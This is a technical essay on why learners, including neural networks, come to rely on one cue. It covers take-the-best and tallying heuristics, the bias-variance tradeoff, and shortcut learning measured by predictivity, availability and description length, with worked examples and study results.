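Two of the other results make take-the-best look less special. A version called Minimalist, which checks the cues in random order, still got 64.7%, so knowing the right order added about one percentage point. Two linear rules that counted a known absence as a point against a city got only about 62%, because they sometimes chose a city the person had never heard of over a familiar one with many known absences. The gap disappeared once Gigerenzer and Goldstein made these rules choose the recognized city first, as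 take-the-best does, so it had come from how the rules handled missing information.

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran a larger contest in 1999. They used 20 datasets, including the German cities, house prices, professors' salaries and high school dropout rates, and they scored each method both on the data they had used to fit it and on new data. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) give the averages:

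| Method | Cues used | Correct in fitting | Correct in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was two points ahead of take-the-best in fitting and three points behind in prediction. It lost nine points between the two tests, compared with four for take-the-best, because its weights also reflected accidents of the sample. This problem is worse with smaller samples.

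Hogarth and Karelaia reanalyzed these datasets, keeping at most five cues in each, and found that simple rules could disagree on only about a third of the pairs. On average, one option dominated the other in 54% of the pairs, and in another 13% the two options had identical cues, so every rule had to guess. They also tested a naive rule that picks the dominant option if there is one and otherwise tosses a coin. It got 68% of the predictions right when half of the data was used for fitting, and take-the-best and tallying beat it by only three or four points. Much of the 71% accuracy achieved by relying on one good reason therefore comes from pairs in which the cues didn't conflict.

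### Flat weights, wrong orders and noise

The same analysis covers which weights favor which rule. The table gives the expected accuracy for four cues when each of the 16 possible options occurs once, the data contain no noise, and the rules use the cues in the right order.

| Rule | Steep weights, such as 0.53, 0.24, 0.13, 0.10 | Flat weights, such as 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 100% | 94% |
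| Tallying | 81% | 87% |
| Tallying, with take-the-best for ties | 93% | 98% |
| Dominance, otherwise a coin toss | 77% | 77% |

(With flat weights, the right answer for five of the 120 pairs depends on the exact values, and every rule gets half credit for those.)

Counting cues works better when their weights are more equal, but plain tallying still does worse than take-the-best here because it produces so many ties. Combining the two rules works best. Take-the-best errs only when it stops too early. With four cues, it is never wrong when the third or fourth cue decides, because at most one cue is left and it has less weight than the deciding cue.

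Plain tallying beats take-the-best when enough comparisons are between an option with only the first cue (100) and one with only the second and third (011). Hogarth and Karelaia constructed a set of 16 options in which two are 100 and six are 011, so this pair makes up a tenth of all comparisons. With compensatory weights, take-the-best then gets 80% right, tallying 83% and the combination 90%.

Tallying also does better on average when the order of the cues is unknown. With four steeply weighted cues, take-the-best averages 79% over all 24 possible orders, compared with 81% for tallying. Take-the-best gets at least 87% when the heaviest cue comes first, whatever the order of the rest. If the order is completely reversed, it gets 63%, which is worse than choosing the dominant option when there is one and tossing a coin otherwise. So a policy that relies on one cue can still do well if it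 is wrong about the minor cues, but not if it is wrong about the main one.

Noise shrinks these differences. In a simulation with the same 16 options, Hogarth and Karelaia added random error to the scores, estimated the validities from half the options and predicted the rest. With steep weights and no error, take-the-best got 91%, tallying 73% and the naive rule 70%. When the typical error was 0.4, somewhat less than the heaviest weight, the three got 62%, 60% and 57%. When it was 1.0, all three were close to 50%, which is chance. Part of the loss came from putting the cues in the wrong order, because with an error of 0.4 the heaviest cue had the highest estimated validity only about half the time.

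Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, call it a key discovery that simple heuristics are more likely to match or beat complex strategies when uncertainty is greater. The simulation illustrates that rules can match one another because none of them can do well. A designer who finds that a one-cue policy scores as high as a sophisticated one should therefore check whether that score is good before concluding that one cue suffices.

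### What to measure in a model's training data

Applying these results to a trained model is again an analogy, and a designer has to decide what the options and cues are. For the mouse, the options could be squares to head for, and the cues could be features of a square, such as whether it is in the corner or has something yellow on it. The better option is the square that leads to more reward.

The designer can then draw a random sample of training situations, compute each cue's validity and discrimination rate, and count the conflicts, which are situations where some cues favor one option and some another. Suppose the sample has 10,000 decisions, the cues conflict in 500 of them, and deciding by the first cue gives the wrong answer in 100 of those. In the other 9,500, every rule that uses the cues in their usual direction gives the same answer. Combining the cues perfectly would therefore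 improve accuracy by at most one percentage point, and learning to do so would increase the training reward by no more than that. The mouse's training mazes had no conflicts, so learning to combine the cues would not have increased the reward at all.

Fitting a linear rule to the sample shows whether the weights are noncompensatory. They probably won't be, and measuring how often the first cue agrees with the full rule is more useful. Where features vary by degree, the designer should also measure agreement on the original values, because converting them to yes-or-no values made simple rules look better than they were in Şimşek's datasets.

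The measure of redundancy is how often two cues agree in the situations where both favor an option. The reason they agree also matters. Large cities tend to have top-league soccer teams because they can support them, and that won't change quickly, but the cheese was in the corner because somebody wrote the maze generator to put it there. Todd and Gigerenzer argue that important cues are likely to stay important when the environment changes somewhat, as April continues to bring showers to northern places. This is plausible for cues with a stable cause, but a high validity in training is no evidence of such a cause, since the mouse's corner had a validity of 1.00 until somebody moved the cheese.

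To gauge the noise, the designer can test the best rule anyone can fit on new situations and compare its accuracy with that of a naive rule that follows dominance and otherwise guesses. If the two are close, accuracy on the training distribution can hardly distinguish a model that uses one cue from one that weighs them all.

The designer should repeat all these measurements on a sample from the expected deployment environment, because conflicts that were rare in training may be common there. The list of cues may also be incomplete, since the network may respond to a feature that nobody measured.

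## Checking whether scarce data favors a simple rule

A learner usually has to estimate from examples how much each cue counts, and a small set of examples can be misleading. That is why, in the 1999 contest, regression fitted the known data better than take-the-best but predicted new data worse. Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results with a standard statistical concept, which also roughly indicates how many examples a learner needs before a more flexible rule works better.

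### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose a hundred people try to learn how London's temperature changes over the year. Each gets readings from a different random set of 30 days and fits a curve to them. The average of the hundred curves may differ from the true pattern, and that difference is the bias of the method. The individual curves also scatter around their average, and the amount of scatter is the variance. Noise is the day-to-day variation that no curve could predict. For squared errors, the three add up:

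expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Gigerenzer and Brighton ran this exercise on London's daily temperatures for the year 2000. They fitted polynomials, which are curves that can bend more times the higher their degree, to samples of 30 readings. Higher-degree curves fitted the samples better, but degree 4 predicted new readings best. They then invented a place whose true temperature pattern was a polynomial of degree 3. A degree-2 curve can't match that pattern however much data it is fitted to, while a degree-10 curve can. With 30 noisy readings, the degree-2 curve still predicted better, because the degree-10 curves bent to follow the noise in their samples.

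Results like this are called less-is-more effects. Using more information would make the predictions worse, even if gathering and processing it took no effort. The simple rule is therefore not giving up accuracy to save effort, which is how heuristics are usually defended. A well-known example comes from investing. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for working out the optimal way to spread money over investments, but he divided his own retirement savings equally. Researchers compared equal division with 14 optimizing methods that each had ten years of stock data to learn from, and none of the 14 consistently earned better returns.

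### Where two rules break even

How many examples are enough depends on the sizes of the bias and the variance. Suppose a one-cue rule has a squared bias of 0.04 and, after n examples, a variance of 0.2/n. A full model that weighs every cue has no bias, but it has more to estimate, so its variance is 2/n. The noise is the same for both. They break even when

0.04 + 0.2/n = 2/n

which gives n = 1.8/0.04 = 45.

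| Examples | Error of the one-cue rule | Error of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.060 | 0.200 |
| 45 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.0002 |

If noisier examples double both variances, the break-even point rises to 90 examples. If the noise stays at its original level but the one-cue rule's bias is halved, its squared bias is 0.01 and the break-even point is 180. The simple rule is therefore most likely to win when examples are few and noisy and its bias is small. With its original bias, more data can't bring its error below 0.04.

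Real data can show the same crossing. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) predicted which of two houses had sold for more, using ten cues such as living space and the number of bedrooms. Take-the-best did better than regression after training on 20 pairs of houses, but worse after 100.

In other data, the simple rule stays ahead at every training size tested so far. Chater and colleagues compared take-the-best on the German cities with a neural network and several other flexible methods. Take-the-best matched or beat them when up to 40% of the cities were used for training, and fell behind after that. But their test set included the training cities, which favors methods that memorize. When Brighton scored the methods only on unseen cities, take-the-best won at every training size. There are only 83 cities, though, so even the largest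 training sets were tiny by the standards of machine learning.

Ignoring information doesn't always reduce variance, either. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best with a greedy version that recalculates the validity of the remaining cues after each step, using only the pairs that earlier cues left undecided. Ordinary take-the-best predicted better in an artificial environment where every cue was as closely related to the right answer as possible and the cues differed in how many pairs they separated. The greedy version predicted better in another environment, where the cues were unrelated to each other and had noncompensatory weights. Neither rule had much bias in either environment, so variance accounted for nearly all of the difference. With noncompensatory weights, take-the-best can always match the full linear rule once it has the right cue order, but it may not learn that order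 efficiently.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

A learner doesn't have to choose between ignoring the data and trusting them completely. Ridge regression, a common statistical method, picks the weights that minimize

squared error on the training data + θ(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₖ²)

With θ at zero, this is ordinary regression. A larger θ pulls the weights toward zero. In Bayesian terms, the learner starts with a prior (a belief held before seeing the data) that the weights are probably small, and θ sets the strength of that belief.

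Parpart and colleagues also assumed that the learner knows whether each cue counts for or against an option. They proved that as the prior becomes stronger, the weights shrink and their relative sizes become equal. Only the relative sizes matter when choosing between two options, so in the limit the method is tallying, and the training data no longer affect its answers.

To get take-the-best, they used a different prior, one that suppresses the data's information about the overlap between cues. At full strength, this prior makes each cue's weight proportional to 2v − 1, where v is the cue's own validity. If the learner then follows whichever cue gives the strongest signal, it makes the same choices as take-the-best. The prior doesn't produce that last step, so they had to add it separately. Their result is therefore a better explanation of why take-the-best can work while ignoring the overlap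 between cues than of why it stops at one cue.

They then varied the strength of the prior on the 20 datasets of the 1999 contest, training on 10, 20 or 115 pairs. With 10 or 20 pairs, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 datasets and take-the-best beat it in 18, so the less-is-more effect was present. But priors of intermediate strength beat both tallying and regression in all 20 datasets, and they usually did best in the version that leads to take-the-best too. When the learner knew the directions of the cues in advance, tallying lost even to regression with almost no prior, so much of regression's error on small samples seems to come from getting those directions wrong.

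A small calculation shows why the middle tends to win. Suppose a fixed guess about a weight has a squared error of 0.04, and an estimate from n examples has a variance of 2/n. With 50 examples, the guess and the estimate are equally good, with an expected squared error of 0.04 each. Their average has an error of only 0.02. In general, if the guess has squared error b² and the estimate has variance v, the best mixture of the two has an error of

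b²v / (b² + v)

which is always smaller than both b² and v.

This counts against the claim that ignoring information is best in itself. Gigerenzer and Brighton had argued that where less is more, a mind would gain nothing from a complex strategy even if it took no effort. But they mostly compared heuristics with methods that rely too heavily on a small sample. A method that uses all the data and gives them the right weight can beat both the heuristics and those methods. On this view, heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions roughly fit the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton come close to this view when they cite ridge regression as an example of helpful bias.

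The result is limited because someone has to choose the strength of the prior. Parpart and colleagues found the best strength from performance on the test pairs, which a learner can't do, and estimating it from a handful of examples would bring back some of the variance. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a theoretical paper, defends early stopping, arguing that when the reliability of the cues is uncertain, the optimal procedure goes through them in order of validity and stops before the end. This procedure optimizes a different quantity, expected free energy, so both results can be right.

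### The work of finding the order

Take-the-best looks up very little information when it decides, but somebody must first work out the order of the cues. Peter Juslin and Magnus Persson calculated that this takes 30,627 comparisons for the German cities (3,403 pairs times nine cues). It is hard to call a heuristic simple if it depends on that much calculation.

In reply, Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, pointed out that people can adopt a cue order from others. They also tested how well the heuristic does when a person has to learn the order from very few cases. Using 19 of the 20 datasets, they trained nine methods on two to ten objects and repeated each simulation 5,000 times. Take-the-best, using the cues' original values, was the most accurate for every training size from three to ten. With seven objects it got 74% of new pairs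 right, compared with 76% when trained on half of all the objects. Seven cities make 21 pairs, so nine cues require 189 comparisons instead of 30,627.

The heuristic did this well even though it usually got the order of the cues wrong. With two to eight training objects, it was more likely to misplace all three of the most valid cues than to put even one of them in its proper place, and the accuracy of the order had little to do with the accuracy of the predictions. The direction of each cue mattered more, and the heuristic got it right about 60% of the time with two objects and about 80% with ten. Order still had some value, since checking the cues in random order did clearly worse.

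Katsikopoulos and colleagues also asked 50 students in Berlin to judge the directions of 51 cues from ten of the environments, without any training data. In seven environments, take-the-best with the majority's directions got 68% right, the same as when it learned from half the objects. In the other three it got 42%, worse than guessing. For example, on the highway segments in one dataset, lower speed limits went with more accidents. A strong prior helps a lot when data are scarce, but a learner that relies on a wrong one will do worse than a learner with no prior.

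Finding a good cue order can take little computation, even with more data. Nine cues allow about 186 million combinations of order and direction. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski, 2019) searched these combinations by moving one cue at a time, and found good ones in a single pass through the cues. Its version of take-the-best did better than logistic regression on three small datasets. On the largest dataset, about the mileage of cars, logistic regression did better at every training size except the smallest.

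These replies work for a person comparing a few facts. For a neural network, the harder question is whether training would produce a simple rule at all.

### Heuristics that emerge from training

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, tested this with meta-learning, which means training a network on many tasks so that it gets good at learning new ones. Each task was a series of ten choices between two options, each with four graded features. The network saw the right answer after each choice, and the feature weights changed from task to task. After training, its parameters stayed fixed, so it had to work out a new task's weights from the examples it had just seen.

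They also put a price on complexity. Training minimized

prediction error + β × description length

where the description length is the number of bits needed to specify the network's parameters. Nobody programmed a heuristic into the network, but which one emerged depended on what the tasks had in common. The researchers then gave people the same kind of task, presented as a sports competition between aliens.

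| What the learner knows in advance | What the network did | What fitted people's choices best |
|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most | Relied on one feature | One feature, for 23 of 28 people |
| The direction of each feature | Weighted all features equally | Equal weights, for all 24 people |
| Neither | Weighted and combined features | The network itself, for 22 of 27 people |

(In the last experiment people saw only two features, because many had done little better than chance with four.)

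With β at zero, the network favored the same heuristics in the first few choices of a task, then moved toward weighted combinations as it saw more examples. Scarce data and a limit on complexity are therefore separate reasons for a learner to use a simple rule. The effect of scarce data fades within a task, whereas the complexity limit kept Binz and colleagues' network on a heuristic for the whole task. Their tasks ended after ten choices, so they don't show how long such a limit would keep a network on one cue with thousands of examples.

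In these experiments the researchers invented the distribution of tasks themselves. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, wanted tasks that resembled real ones, so they had the language model Claude 2 generate them. It first proposed features and a target to predict from them, then generated their values. They collected about 7,000 decision tasks for each of three conditions: features ranked by importance, features all positively related to the target, and no instructions about ranking or direction. They trained a network on each set, without a penalty for complexity.

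They calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from economics, for each network's weights. It is 0 when all the weights are equal, and with four features it reaches 0.75 when one feature has all the weight. The averages were 0.34 for the ranked tasks, 0.07 for the tasks with known directions and 0.18 for the rest. The order is the same as in the earlier study, and Jagadish and colleagues describe the network for the ranked tasks as deciding on one reason. That description seems too strong, because weights of 0.53, 0.24, 0.13 and 0.10 have a Gini coefficient of 0.35, and with graded features a learner with those weights still uses all four.

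The networks predicted people well. In the two decision experiments the researchers used for comparison, where participants knew neither ranking nor direction, the network trained on Claude's tasks best accounted for an estimated 73% of participants in one and 63% in the other. The study's 15 experiments also included some on how people learn the relation between two quantities. About three quarters of the relations Claude produced for that part were straight lines, and these tended to slope upward. The network trained on these relations learned rising lines with a little over half the error it had on falling ones. Plentiful data from many tasks had given it a strong prior for new tasks with few examples, and the prior helped when the new task resembled the old ones.

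### Common and rare situations

Applying these studies to large trained models is an inference. The relevant quantity is the number of examples the model has had of a given kind of situation, which can be very small even in a huge training set. Suppose the two rules from the worked example are trained on ten million situations. A kind that makes up a tenth of them has a million examples, and there the full model's error is practically zero while the one-cue rule's remains at 0.04. A kind that occurs once in a million has ten examples, and there the one-cue rule still has the lower error, 0.06 compared with 0.20 for the full model.

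For common situations, scarce data is a poor justification for a model's reliance on one cue. The model may rely on the cue for other reasons, such as training that favors rules with short descriptions, but it has had enough data to do better. For rare situations the justification still holds, with the qualification from Parpart and colleagues that leaning heavily on a good cue usually works better than discarding all the others. The calculation treats each kind of situation separately, but in practice a model applies what it has learned from common situations to rare ones. This helps if the same cues work in both and hurts if they don't, as happened with the students' guesses about speed limits.

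A designer can check whether scarce data favors a simple rule by training the rule and a flexible model on increasingly large samples, then plotting their errors on new cases separately for each kind of situation. More caution about small samples is unnecessary in situations where the flexible model already has much lower error. If the simple rule still has lower error, it may be the safer choice for now, and collecting more examples of that kind would show whether it remains so.

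The calculation assumes that new cases come from the same environment as the training data. In the mouse's training mazes, running to the corner has no bias and almost no variance, so the calculation favors it at any sample size. Adding another million mazes with the cheese in the corner would still provide no examples with the cheese somewhere else.

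## Finding which cue a neural network will rely on

Take-the-best starts with the most valid cue, so anyone who knows the validities can predict which cue it will use. Neural networks are harder to predict, because a trained network may rely on a less valid cue that is easier to extract from its input.

After researchers trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, for example, it accepted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", since both contain the same words. Word overlap was a fairly good cue in training, where one sentence did follow from the other in 90% of the examples that had it. But the remaining 10% were evidence against the cue, and researchers could recover who did what to whom from BERT's internal representations with more than 90% accuracy. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering,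 Jha and colleagues, 2021) asks why a model would use the weaker cue in such a case. It proposes that the choice depends on how easily the model can extract each cue and on how much evidence the training data contain against the weaker one.

### Predictivity and availability

The distinction between a cue's predictivity and its availability, in its current form, comes from *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023). Predictivity is how often the cue indicates the right answer, which is the same as its validity if the cue always favors one answer or the other. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue. The two are hard to separate in natural data, so Hermann and colleagues generated their own data.

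Each example belongs to one of two classes and has two hidden numbers, one for the core cue and one for the shortcut cue. The sign of each number points to a class. The numbers vary around +μ in one class and −μ in the other, so a larger μ makes the sign right more often. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 0.90, and a μ of 1.04 gives 0.85. The network doesn't receive the hidden numbers themselves. Its input is a list of 100 values,

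input = α₁z₁w₁ + α₂z₂w₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the hidden numbers, w₁ and w₂ are fixed random directions, and α₁ and α₂ determine how large each cue appears in the input. Making α 64 times as large for the shortcut as for the core cue makes the shortcut much more available, but it is right exactly as often as before.

### Shortcut bias

Some reliance on a shortcut can be optimal as long as the environment stays the same. Suppose the core cue has a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut 0.85, and that their errors have the same 0.6 correlation as in these experiments. The best possible classifier then gives the shortcut about 40% as much weight as the core cue and gets 90.7% right, compared with 90% using the core cue alone. If the errors were independent, using both cues would raise accuracy to 95%.

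Hermann and colleagues accordingly measure how far a network departs from the optimal classifier. They test it on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two hidden numbers, including many where the cues disagree. For a model that agrees with each cue at least half the time, their measure comes to

reliance = 2 × (share of answers matching the shortcut − share matching the core cue)

It is +1 for a model that uses only the shortcut and −1 for one that uses only the core cue. The optimal classifier in the example matches the core cue on about 92% of the test points and the shortcut on about 58%, so its reliance is about −0.67. Shortcut bias is the difference:

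shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

A network that matches each cue on 75% of the points has a reliance of zero but a shortcut bias of 0.67.

When both cues had a predictivity of 0.90, the optimal classifier relied on them equally, but the networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core cue even if it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues then set the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85 and amplified it 64 times as much as the core cue, and the bias toward the shortcut grew as they added layers. In another test, both cues had a predictivity of 0.90 and the shortcut was amplified 32 times as much as the core cue. Networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLUs, which output zero for any negative input, had a larger bias than networks of the same size with linear units.

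Availability also mattered in images. ResNet-18, a standard image network, had to classify pictures containing a colored circle and a colored square. When the circle had four times the area of the square, the network was biased toward the circle's color even when that color was the less predictive cue. In photographs of water birds and land birds, the bird itself indicated the right class 99% of the time. As the background became more predictive in training, the network's accuracy fell sharply on photos where bird and background disagreed, much more than an optimal classifier's would have. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing its color made the network rely more on the bird. A designer can therefore sometimes weaken a shortcut without changing how well it predicts.

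### The kernel explanation

A network could cancel out the amplification by giving the larger cue smaller weights. One explanation for why it doesn't comes from the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how a training step on one input changes a network's output on another. For very wide networks the kernel stays nearly constant during training, and one can break it down into patterns called eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue λ that determines how fast the network learns it. After training time t at learning rate η, the share of a pattern's error that remains is

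e^(−ηλt)

If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network still has 63% of its initial error on the slower-learned pattern when its error on the faster one has fallen to 1%.

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to calculate how much a network's predictions depend on the size of each cue. In a linear network, both cues matter equally by this measure. In a ReLU network, the cue with the larger product of α and μ matters more, so availability can outweigh predictivity. With predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85, the shortcut would need only 1.24 times the core cue's amplification to matter as much. A real network may change cues at a different ratio, because the proof covers very wide networks with one hidden layer, assumes that each class is tightly clustered, and replaces the kernel with a quadratic approximation. Even then, the two cues first differ in the ninth derivative, so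 the result indicates the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption of tight clusters. They studied data in which most examples fall into clusters that share the shortcut. If the cluster centers lie at right angles to one another, a fully trained linear network gives the direction of a cluster a weight of size

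πm / (σ² + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its center from zero, and σ² is the average spread within clusters. Take m = 1 and compare a cluster holding 45% of the data with one holding 5%. If σ² is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.980, so the size of the cluster hardly matters. If σ² is 0.5, they are 0.47 and 0.09, and the larger cluster has five times the influence.

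This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased. Hermann and colleagues measure bias by subtracting the reliance that is optimal on the training data, and the weights in the formula are the best linear fit to that data. A network can therefore have no shortcut bias and still depend heavily on a shortcut that fails in deployment.

Lim and colleagues also tried to measure availability in real images, by how closely a labeling of the images matches the patterns the kernel learns fastest. In the bird photos, the labeling the network had learned was on average more available than the correct one. The evidence is fairly weak, since the difference was 0.015 with a spread of 0.045 over five runs under the usual training loss, and they had identified the learned labeling from the network's answers. The measure also missed a shortcut when they shrank the birds and trained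 a network from scratch. That network's answers followed the background most closely, although the background scored as less available than the correct labels. The network had first learned to call every bird a land bird, because most of them were, and learned to use the background later.

Availability also depends on what a network has already learned. On pictures in which most cats were dark and most dogs were light, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied on color. One already trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection that includes cats and dogs, relied more on the animal.

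### The description-length account

The kernel formulas contain the proportions of the training data but not the amount. In Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, the amount is central. Their theory treats training as compression. Imagine sending somebody the labels of a training set in as few bits as possible. You first describe a model that predicts the labels, then send whatever information the model's predictions leave out. A complicated model takes longer to describe but leaves less to send. Apart from a constant that is the same for every model, the expected total is

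total bits = model cost + N × excess cost per label

where N is the number of training examples and the excess cost is how many more bits each label takes than it would with perfect knowledge of the probabilities. The theory is that a network ends up with the model that has the lowest total.

Suppose a simple model has cost L₁ and excess cost d₁, and a richer one has a higher cost L₂ and a lower excess cost d₂. The totals are equal when L₁ + Nd₁ = L₂ + Nd₂, which gives

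N = (L₂ − L₁) / (d₁ − d₂) = extra model bits / bits saved per label

Suppose using the core cue takes 2,000 more bits than using the shortcut but saves 0.1 bit per label. The core cue then gives a smaller total beyond 20,000 examples. If a richer model that also picks up signs of which environment an example came from takes another 30,000 bits and saves another 0.02 bit per label, it gives the smallest total beyond 1.5 million examples. The table shows the totals if the shortcut model takes 1,000 bits and the richest model uses no excess bits on the labels.

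| Training examples | Shortcut | Core cue | Core cue plus signs of the environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,120 | 3,020 | 33,000 |
| 20,000 | 3,400 | 3,400 | 33,000 |
| 100,000 | 13,000 | 5,000 | 33,000 |
| 1,500,000 | 181,000 | 33,000 | 33,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,201,000 | 203,000 | 33,000 |

More data removes the simple shortcut because its mistakes keep adding up, while the extra length needed to describe a better model is counted only once. With enough examples, the same tradeoff favors a more complicated model over one that uses only the core cue, because even a tiny gain in accuracy outweighs the extra description length, whether or not the gain would carry over to another environment. For example, a hospital's scanner may leave a faint mark on its images. If patients at that hospital are ill more often, recognizing the mark improves predictions slightly in training but may cause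 errors at a hospital that wasn't in the training data.

There may be no range of dataset sizes in which the core cue wins. If the richest model needed only 300 more bits than the core-cue model, it would overtake the shortcut at about 19,000 examples, before the core-cue model could. If the core cue predicts perfectly, the richer model saves no bits on the data and never takes over. The upper threshold therefore matters mainly when the core cue leaves some errors.

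Before this theory, researchers had measured in bits how hard a cue is to learn. Lovering and colleagues trained small networks on sequences of ten numbers, using the presence of the number 2 as the shortcut. When the core cue was the presence of the number 1, it took about 300 bits to learn, similar to the shortcut. The networks then stopped making errors once only 0.1% of training examples contained the shortcut without the core cue. When the core cue was that the first and last numbers match, it took about 400,000 bits to learn, and the networks still made errors after training on many such examples. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applies the measure to GPT-2 models trained by reward and finds that they tend to rely on features that are easier to extract.

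### The colored-digit experiments

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits. A small network had to decide whether each digit was 5 or higher. The images came from two artificial environments, one with high digits in red and low digits in green, and the other with the colors reversed.

In the first experiment, a quarter of the images came from one environment and three quarters from the other, so color alone gave the right answer 75% of the time, while the shape of the digit always did. Color left 0.81 bits of uncertainty per label, so switching to shape could remove at most that much. Networks trained on few examples relied on color, and those trained on more relied on shape.

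In the second experiment, the environments were equally common, which made color useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape could be right at most 85% of the time, leaving 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. Each image had a watermark, a column of 32 pixels in one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorized all 100 patterns could identify an image's environment and then work out the label from the color, even when the label had been flipped. The networks relied on shape with intermediate amounts of data but switched to the watermark with more, and the watermark would be useless in a new environment with other patterns.

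The researchers then varied the task. The networks switched to shape earlier when color was noisier, and to the watermark later when there were more patterns to memorize. Across all the settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks changed cues gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch.

This is impressive, but it follows partly from how simplicity is measured. Marty and colleagues estimate how simple a cue is by training a network on data in which only that cue is informative and adding up its excess errors until it has learned the cue. A "simple" cue is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples, so the network naturally relies on such cues when examples are few. The calculation also gets the switching points about right, which is more surprising. Doing the same for a large model would be difficult, since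 one would have to isolate each cue and retrain the model many times.

They suggest that limiting the training data can keep a network relying on the core cue. That could work if designers knew both thresholds, but they rarely will. Removing the watermark or adding more environments seems safer, since neither requires knowing the thresholds.

### Where the two accounts differ

If two cues are equally predictive, both accounts favor the easier one. For the mouse, switching from the corner to the cheese's appearance would save no bits per training maze, so the switch would never be worthwhile.

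The kernel and description-length accounts differ when the core cue is better and a designer adds more data of the same kind. Under the kernel account, reliance on the shortcut should stay the same because the proportions do, while under the description-length account it should fade. (The calculation with bias and variance showed the same advantage of flexible models on large samples.) A designer can check by training copies of a network on, say, 10,000, 100,000 and a million examples, then testing which cue each uses. If reliance on the shortcut stays the same, more of the same data probably won't help, and the designer should change the mix of examples or make the shortcut less available.

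The existing experiments don't show which account is right. Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 examples throughout their main experiments, which may have been too few to make the core cue worth learning. Marty and colleagues varied the amount of data but not the size of each cue in the image.

The accounts also differ on training time. In the kernel account, a slow cue may only need more steps, while the description-length account assumes that training finds the best model. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The cue was whether a hidden half of the positions in a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones. Longer strings make such a cue less available, and random label errors make it less predictive. The table gives the accuracy of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 18-digit strings without label errors, where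 guessing would get 50%.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / test | Steps in proportion to data: training / test |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99% / 54% | 82% / 49% |
| 8,000 | 89% / 76% | 87% / 71% |
| 24,000 | 59% / 55% | 79% / 61% |
| 80,000 | 51% / 50% | 100% / 100% |

With a fixed number of training steps, the transformer did best on 8,000 examples and learned nothing from 80,000. When it trained for ten times as many steps, it learned the cue perfectly from the larger set. More data therefore favors the better cue only if the network trains long enough to learn it.

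The kind of network matters as well. Paren found that transformers handled noisy cues better, while multilayer perceptrons, which are simpler networks without attention, handled cues of low availability better. In one test, five easy cues were each right 60% of the time and a harder one was always right. When trained on an endless supply of fresh examples instead of 8,000 fixed ones, the multilayer perceptron improved, while the transformer often did worse. The comparison isn't clean, because the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, but it is a good reason to test the network one plans to use.

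### Setting the cues in conflict

The direct way to find out which cue a trained model uses is to test it on inputs where the cues point to different answers. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues did this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified the pictures by texture, while people mostly went by shape. Many researchers concluded that these networks are biased toward texture.

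Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, identify several flaws in the test. The software that made the pictures often let shape leak into the texture, or left one cue barely visible. In a picture of a keyboard with elephant texture, for instance, the keyboard is unrecognizable. The usual score is also only a ratio:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

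A model that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% recognizes very little, but it gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. The test also usually counts only answers from a short list of classes. When Kim and colleagues allowed every class that the networks knew, average accuracy on the test's existing pictures was 4% for shape and 21% for texture. On a new set that they built with clearer cues, the figures were 46% and 63%. They score sensitivity to each cue separately. They chose classes that people recognize mainly by shape or mainly by texture, so the results may not carry over to objects where both matter.

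Another approach is to remove one cue at a time. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) smoothed out the texture of photos, and a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. When they destroyed local shape by cutting the photos into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces, it kept only 28%, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods and 76% for people. These figures count against a simple texture bias, but the shuffling was the stronger change. By the paper's measures, it left less than a fifth of the shape, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one used left about half of the texture.

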